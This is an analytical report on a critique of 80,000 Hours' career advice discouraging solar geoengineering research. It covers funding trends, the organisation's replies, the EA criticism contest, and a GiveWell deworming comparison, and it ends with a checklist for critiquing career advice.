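80,000 Hours accepts this way of thinking. Its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) calls the words "on the margin" crucial to the question 80,000 Hours tries to answer. Its climate profile also encourages readers to look for important but neglected areas within climate change. Futerman complains that Hilton did not apply the idea to solar geoengineering.

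Futerman put the core research community at about 100 people, a figure from a 2020 book chapter, and estimated that about five worked on global catastrophic or existential risk. He gives no source for the second number, though with so few people he would probably have known most of them. He also notes that the Oxford programme, the only organisation Hilton mentions in the profile, was no longer very active, so it was a poor guide to where research was happening.

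The field has since received much more money. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts $214 million of funding from 2021 to 2025, 11 times as much as from 2011 to 2015, and another $154 million committed from 2026 onwards. Its total for 2011–2015 is $19.1 million, while Open Philanthropy estimated about $11 million a year in 2013, so the two probably count different things. Stardust alone has raised $75 million. ARIA has a budget of £56.8 million for 22 projects, some on related ideas such as thickening sea ice, and the University of Chicago plans to hire 10 permanent faculty. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a summit on intervening in the climate in Reykjavik in October 2026.

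Futerman cited a US federal research plan as a sign of momentum, but SRM360 finds less than $400,000 in committed US government funding from 2026. Britain accounts for 94% of the money governments have committed. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the seventh largest funder, so a grant-maker close to EA has kept funding the field after 80,000 Hours warned readers away from it.

Whether this makes the field crowded depends on what it is compared with. Spending on solar geoengineering averaged about $44 million a year from 2021 to 2025, while philanthropists gave around $15 billion to cutting emissions in 2024 alone. In the profile, Hilton put annual spending on reducing risks from AI at $10–50 million and treated that problem as more neglected than climate change. Solar geoengineering would have looked neglected by the same standard.

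The distribution of the money matters more for Futerman's argument. SRM360 estimates that 51% of funding through 2025 went to research, 28% to Stardust and 21% to non-profits that raise awareness or do advocacy. Segall and Margetts, who manage a small non-profit called Climate Hub, argued on the EA Forum in 2026 that governance and advocacy still receive less than $15 million a year. They disclose that their own organisation does this work, but their estimate fits SRM360's figures. An extra climate modeller probably makes less difference than in 2022. Research on existential risk is probably still neglected because so few people worked on it to begin with, although it isn't listed separately in any of these totals.

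Opponents of solar geoengineering have also become more active. Futerman argues that if 80,000 Hours believed the technology was dangerous, it should have told readers that campaigning against it might be valuable. He cites a 2021 letter against a planned Harvard experiment as a campaign that worked. This is one of his best objections, because Hilton's premises support campaigning at least as well as they support staying out of the field.

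It is less clear how much one more campaigner would add now. In January 2022, about 400 scholars proposed an agreement that would ban public funding, patents, outdoor experiments and deployment. Hartzmark and Shue report that advisers to the UN Human Rights Council and Germany's environment agency have since recommended bans, and that Mexico has announced measures against experiments. But Lazard notes in *Planetary Power* (2026) that the UN Environment Assembly has failed to adopt either of the two resolutions it considered, while states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage. People who could get binding rules passed could still contribute, whichever rules they favour.

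People draw opposite conclusions from the growth of private funding. CleanTechnica (2026) calls it folly to develop a technology that would only enable profit-driven deployment by companies such as Stardust. Others would say that such companies make careful researchers more necessary. As Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, the company wants governments as its customers, so public officials would have a chance to refuse. To use that chance well, they would need independent advice, which a cautious person could provide without advancing the technology.

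### The comparison with AI interpretability

80,000 Hours recommends research into how AI systems work, known as interpretability, despite its risks. Futerman's point about interpretability shows that the organisation does not treat every risk from research as decisive. But the benefits could still outweigh the risks in one field and not the other.

In 2022 several wealthy companies were already competing to build more powerful AI. If safety-minded researchers had stayed away, the companies would have continued with less understanding of their own systems. Nobody was running a solar geoengineering programme then, and the field had only about 100 core researchers, so it might have slowed noticeably if a few dozen talented people had avoided it. Staying away could therefore prevent more harm in solar geoengineering than in AI. The two cases have since become more alike, because Stardust and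 ARIA will go ahead whatever readers of 80,000 Hours decide. The analogy between them is still weaker than Futerman suggests, because AI companies already sell what they build and no country has yet decided to cool the planet.

### Futerman's replacement advice

Futerman ends by drafting what 80,000 Hours should say instead. 80,000 Hours would tell readers that it is highly uncertain whether solar geoengineering research is very good, very bad or neither, and in what circumstances the technology would reduce existential risk. It would then recommend meta-research to people well suited to it, without endorsing or rejecting any particular kind of research until more is known.

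This describes the evidence better than Hilton's text does. But it has a problem as careers advice, because someone could say of almost any obscure and uncertain field that the stakes might be enormous, that hardly anyone has studied it, and that a few people should find out whether further study is wise. A careers adviser has to rank such fields against each other, and can't do that from their uncertainty alone.

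A high ranking is justified if the risk is large, research can answer the question, and somebody will act on the answer. The size of the risk depends heavily on the disputed figure for climate change. Suppose solar geoengineering could halve the existential risk from warming, and meta-research raised the chance of a correct decision by one percentage point. If the risk from warming were 1 in 10,000, Hilton's upper figure, the research would reduce existential risk by 1 in 2 million. If it were 1%, which is within Halstead's range, the reduction would be 1 in 20,000. Both estimates leave out the value of preventing a harmful programme, which could be larger. On whether research can answer the question, Tang and Kemp thought the overall comparison "largely unanswerable" for now. The studies that ARIA funded give some reason to doubt that anybody will act on the answer.

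Futerman partly answers this elsewhere in the post, where he names narrower projects. One is to study how to reduce the catastrophic risks that solar geoengineering would create. Another is to compare it with climate change in the unlikely scenarios where either would do the most damage. A researcher could make progress on these without settling the whole question, and funders such as ARIA could use the results when choosing what to support. The replacement text would give readers more guidance if it named these projects.

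## How 80,000 Hours replied and what the critique achieved

80,000 Hours has not adopted Futerman's replacement text, but its staff replied to his post. The post has four comments, all from Futerman or people at 80,000 Hours, and a modest score of 26 from readers' votes.

### The exchange under the post

Arden, from 80,000 Hours, replied first, saying that Hilton, the profile's author, was away and that the organisation would look at the criticism in a couple of weeks. Futerman apologised for writing so much about a few lines, said it was important for 80,000 Hours to get this right, and offered to talk. Arden agreed and said that Hilton would get in touch if a conversation seemed helpful. Nobody says in the comments whether they had one.

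Hilton himself replied that he had meant advancing the technology could be harmful, which he believed "with a fair degree of uncertainty", not that all research on the subject seemed bad. He added that he was trying to recommend only "the very best things to do", so some research could be good without making the list. He also said that his reviewers had "pretty much all agreed" that this research was not among the best options, partly because it might do harm, and that he was largely deferring to them.

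The table sets these points against Futerman's seven objections.

| Futerman's objection | Hilton's answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The profile muddles its terms | None | Carbon capture and storage still appears as carbon removal |
| Nothing supports the claim that the risks could exceed those of climate change | Partial: an option can miss a shortlist without being that dangerous | The claim, and a citation that does not support it |
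| Severe warming would be unprecedented too | None | The whole objection |
| Termination shock requires particular conditions | None | The whole objection |
| Research is not the same as advancing the technology | Direct: Hilton agrees | A heading that excludes research |
| The profile omits the dangers of not doing research, and marginal impact | Partial: calling other options better implies a comparison | The comparison itself, and the outdated Oxford programme |
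| Sorting risks into direct and indirect ones misses how they combine | None | The whole objection |

Hilton and Futerman agreed on more than the post suggests. Both thought some research might be useful and some might be dangerous. But Hilton's clarification means the heading is wrong by his own account, and people who read only the profile will not see his comment.

The point about the shortlist is fair, but it only justifies leaving solar geoengineering out. An adviser who picks the best four options out of 30 needs some reason to prefer those four, but doesn't have to believe that the other 26 do harm. Hilton could have omitted solar geoengineering without comment, as he did with careers in adapting to warming. Instead he called some work on it potentially harmful, and that claim needs its own evidence.

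A warning can also deter people whom an omission would not. 80,000 Hours tells people to consider their personal fit, so someone with an unusual talent for an unlisted field might reasonably choose it anyway. But if the work is harmful, that talent increases the harm, so the people best suited to studying solar geoengineering have the most reason to be put off by the warning. And since the reviewers ranked the field low partly because of its potential harm, the shortlist argument still relies on the claim that Futerman said lacked evidence.

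Deferring to reviewers is reasonable for someone who writes about many subjects, but their agreement is stronger evidence if they formed their opinions independently. Suppose four reviewers each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all four agree, they are about 97% likely to be right if they judged independently, but only 70% likely if three are repeating the fourth's opinion.

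Readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, because 80,000 Hours has not published the reviewers' reasoning. Hilton does not say whether he meant Halstead, Goodwin Gibbins, Johannes Ackva and Luca Righetti, the four people he thanks in the profile. He also doesn't tell readers that the advice on solar geoengineering came largely from reviewers. One sentence saying so would have helped them decide how much to trust the advice.

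### The profile in July 2026

Almost four years later, the 80,000 Hours profile still contained both passages word for word. The heading excluded solar geoengineering, and Hilton had not added the distinction he drew in his reply. The Oxford programme was still the only organisation he named for geoengineering research.

Other parts of the page had changed since Hilton's 2022 copy on the EA Forum. The edits corrected a misspelling of IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, changed "substantial more direct" to "substantially more direct", and reworded a question about indirect risk to specify human extinction. None of this affects the advice on solar geoengineering. The acknowledgements do not mention Futerman, and no change to the disputed passages can be credited to the post. The page does list the Wanser interview as further reading, and readers who follow it up can find the case for research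 there.

80,000 Hours may have left the passages unchanged partly because its increasing focus on AI left less time to maintain a climate page. There is no direct evidence for this, and it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the organisation returned to climate change when it updated its problem rankings in 2024, which would have been a natural time to correct the passages.

The rest of the page suggests general neglect more than a decision to reject Futerman's criticisms. For example, it still gives the 2022 estimate of annual spending on reducing risks from AI, although 80,000 Hours presumably follows that subject more closely than any other. The organisation also seems to have responded to another outside critic by modestly improving how it vets positions for its job board.

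Futerman therefore got a public clarification and revealed the reviewers' role. The research he wanted has continued in any case. The EA Forum's climate engineering topic shows that his RESILIENCER project later released a workshop report on solar geoengineering research and existential risk. Nothing suggests that the critique led to it.

### The criticism contest

Some descriptions link the post to the prizes of the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. Red teaming means looking for weaknesses in a plan, argument or piece of work. The organisers, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), set a deadline of 1 September 2022. The contest attracted 341 submissions, and the judges awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of them. Three authors shared $65,000 in top prizes, seven runners-up received $5,000 each, and 20 honourable mentions received $1,000 each.

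Futerman's post is not among the named winners. Gavin Leech, a judge who read 170 entries, later published a list of his favourites, which included some entries without prizes but not Futerman's.

It is unconfirmed whether Futerman entered the contest. The timing would fit, since he dated many of his web references 28 August 2022, four days before the deadline. The subject would also fit, as the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page describes the contest as being for writing that "critically engages with theory or work" from the EA community. But Futerman does not mention the contest in the post, and it is unconfirmed whether the post carried the contest's tag. The post could have been entered without the tag, because Vaintrob and colleagues also accepted entries through a form and let people nominate other authors' work.

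If he did enter, the lack of a prize is weak evidence about the post's quality. Only about one submission in 11 won, and the organisers did not publish their list of roughly 60 finalists. Winning might have helped in practice, though, because the organisers hoped to meet winners and help them turn their criticisms into changes.

### How the post compares with the winners

Vaintrob and colleagues wanted to reward work by how much it changed the judges' minds about something important. The judges published what they liked and disliked about each winner. Their comments are a useful standard for assessing Futerman's post, although nobody knows what the judges thought of it.

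The judges liked critics to choose important targets. They praised one runner-up, which examined $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, for scrutinising an influential funder and concentrating on major errors. 80,000 Hours is influential too, but the disputed passages total only about 250 words. They matter mainly to people who are set on working on climate change and might have considered solar geoengineering, and Futerman does not estimate how many such people there are.

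Futerman took up one of the organisers' suggestions for checking accuracy and followed a citation back to its source. Vaintrob and colleagues noted that such work is often thankless. He found that Halstead's paper contradicts the point it is cited for, and this remains the most useful part of the post because any reader can check it in a few minutes.

Futerman's own mistakes, such as stating double the actual cooling from Pinatubo and misquoting "unprecedented scale", would probably not have ruled out a prize. The judges gave $5,000 to an evaluation of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, even though they noticed that the evaluation proposed handing work to an organisation that had already disbanded. But mistakes are more awkward in a post that accuses someone else of using evidence carelessly.

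Leech found that most entrants made the same points, some of which critics had been making since 2011. One was that people in EA are too confident about which problems matter most. Leech considered this probably the fairest criticism he hears from outsiders, and Futerman's general call for more uncertainty is a version of it. Futerman's specific arguments about solar geoengineering were less familiar, especially his rough calculation about nuclear winter.

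Futerman does well on recommendations. The judges found the suggestions vague even in several of the runners-up, whereas he drafted new wording that 80,000 Hours could have used on the page as written. However, one of their reservations about Jennifer Lin's $20,000-winning review of an influential forecast of when very advanced AI might arrive also applies to him. The judges thought Lin could have done more for people who must make decisions while the arguments remain unsettled. A student choosing a postgraduate course is in that position, and Futerman mainly tells the student in his draft that the answer is unknown.

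The judges also criticised one winner for listing problems without saying which were most important. Futerman begins his seven issues with terminology, the least important of them, and does not name what he considers the profile's "biggest failure" until the sixth. Hilton did not answer the first issue or most of the sixth. Someone replying to a long list can easily pick the points with simple answers, so a shorter post might have got a fuller reply.

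Leech regretted that the contest had led people to present ordinary disagreements and improvements as more hostile than they were. Futerman's post does this to some extent, calling the advice "a cop out". The friendly replies suggest that the tone did no harm, but several of his points were corrections he could have sent in an email.

### A critique that changed a recommendation

One of the $1,000 winners had a much clearer effect. The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* re-examined an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends where people should donate. GiveWell had assumed that treating children for parasitic worms raised their later incomes for 40 years, with no decline. The institute compared this with data from the main study GiveWell used, which had followed participants for about 20 years, with follow-ups after about 10, 15 and 20 years. It found that the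 benefit shrank by around 12% a year, which would reduce the total benefit by 60%.

GiveWell changed its model as a result, and Cohen, a senior researcher there, credits the institute's criticism in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*. Cohen had said in an earlier response that making the change sooner would have redirected $2–8 million in grants.

However, Cohen thought the institute had overstated the problem. It had taken the average of the three follow-ups as its starting value, then reduced the benefit from there. If the benefit was already falling between the follow-ups, their average must be lower than the benefit at the first follow-up.

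If the benefit at 10 years is 1 and falls by 12% a year, it is 0.88⁵ ≈ 0.53 at 15 years and 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28 at 20 years. The average of the three is about 0.60, so a calculation that wrongly starts from the average should start about 66% higher. The institute's 60% reduction left 40% of the original benefit. Raising that by 66% gives about 66% of the original, a reduction of roughly a third. This simplified calculation shows how one choice could explain much of the disagreement. In February 2023 the Happier Lives Institute called GiveWell's higher starting value reasonable and revised its estimate of the fall in cost-effectiveness from 60–70% to 10–30%.

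The institute's first figure was less accurate than anything in Futerman's post, yet its critique led GiveWell to make a change. One reason is that GiveWell had published a model with a specific assumption that others could test and replace, whereas Hilton wrote only that the risks "could be larger". That gave critics no number to correct, and the reviewers' reasons were not public. GiveWell could also calculate how much money the error had misdirected. 80,000 Hours would find it much harder to count the people who stayed out of a field because of one paragraph.

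GiveWell is also better at recording corrections. When Cohen found that the updated estimate had misclassified a study, an editor's note gave the original sentence and explained the change. 80,000 Hours left Hilton's clarification in a comment on another website. Differences between the organisations, as well as between the critiques, therefore help explain the different outcomes. There was no model for Futerman to rebuild, but he could have asked how likely the reviewers thought it was that research would do harm, which would have given both sides something definite to discuss.

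### A checklist for critiquing career advice

The contest's organisers collected general tips for critics in *Resource for criticisms and red teaming*. The steps below are specific to career advice and come from what Futerman did well or badly.

1. **Copy out the advice and separate its claims.** Futerman quoted both passages in full, so readers could check his interpretation and notice when he later misquoted one of them.
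2. **Ask the author what any ambiguous sentence means before publishing.** Hilton explained in a few lines what he had meant by work that could "advance" the technology, after Futerman had given the question a whole section. It is also worth asking who reviewed the advice and what persuaded them. Alex Bates, who won the largest prize for work on GiveWell's models, first asked on the forum whether those models were the right ones to criticise, and the judges recommended the example to others.
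3. **Read every source cited for the advice.** This produced Futerman's most convincing objection.
4. **Look for the organisation's best argument elsewhere.** Halstead's case for delaying research had appeared on 80,000 Hours' own podcast, but Futerman does not answer it.
5. **Check the critique's own figures, and disclose any interest.** Futerman disclosed his connection to RESILIENCER, but did not catch the error about Pinatubo.
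6. **Start with the objection that would most change what a reader does.** For Futerman, that was the difference between studying the technology and advancing it, which he reached only in his fifth issue.
7. **Suggest the smallest edit that would correct each fault.** Removing "(but not solar geoengineering)" from the heading would have taken seconds. Futerman proposed a complete replacement, which 80,000 Hours could accept only by changing its overall position.
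8. **Return to the page a few months later.** Futerman did not answer Hilton's comment under the post, where he could have asked him to put the clarification in the profile.
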